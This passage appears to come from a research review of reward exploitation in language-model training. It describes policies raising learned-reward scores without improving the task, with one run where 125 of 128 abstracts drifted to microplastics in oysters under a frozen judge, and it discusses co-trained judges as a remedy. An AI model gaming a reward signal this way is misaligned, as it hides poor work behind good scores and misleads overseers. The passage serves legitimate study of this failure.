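A policy exploits a learned reward when it raises its score without doing the task better. This happened during R-AIRL training. With Qwen2.5 on science questions, the learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy did not, and this was more common when the classifier scored more tokens.

Searching too hard for high reward can make a language model's output worse even without further training. Rafailov and colleagues studied a summarisation model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model's token probabilities imply a reward, so searching more widely for probable summaries also searches for higher reward. Keeping five candidates at each step instead of one raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones by 10 to 15%. With even more candidates, the summaries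 became extremely long and the rate fell. This reward comes from preferences instead of demonstrations, but the rewards that Li and colleagues derive from logits have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own judgement could amplify its biases and reward itself for false statements that fit its habits.

Bou and colleagues trained a language model to write abstracts for research papers. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the prompt didn't mention the subject. In one run, the reward came from a judge with frozen weights, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the subject and a real abstract for comparison. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, almost all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed about as varied as before.

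Continued training of the judge removes weaknesses after the policy finds them. On the grant abstracts, the judge's accuracy on new outputs repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on stored older outputs stayed high. Once training ends, anyone who reuses the judge has a frozen reward again, and a new policy may find weaknesses that the old one never explored. The Haiku run doesn't show how serious this would be, because that judge had never trained on the task. A direct test would freeze the final judge from a successful run and train a different base model against it. The main experiments with RARO, RAL and R-AIRL all train the policy and the reward together, so the evidence for reusing their rewards comes from reranking, which gives a policy far less opportunity to exploit errors than training does.
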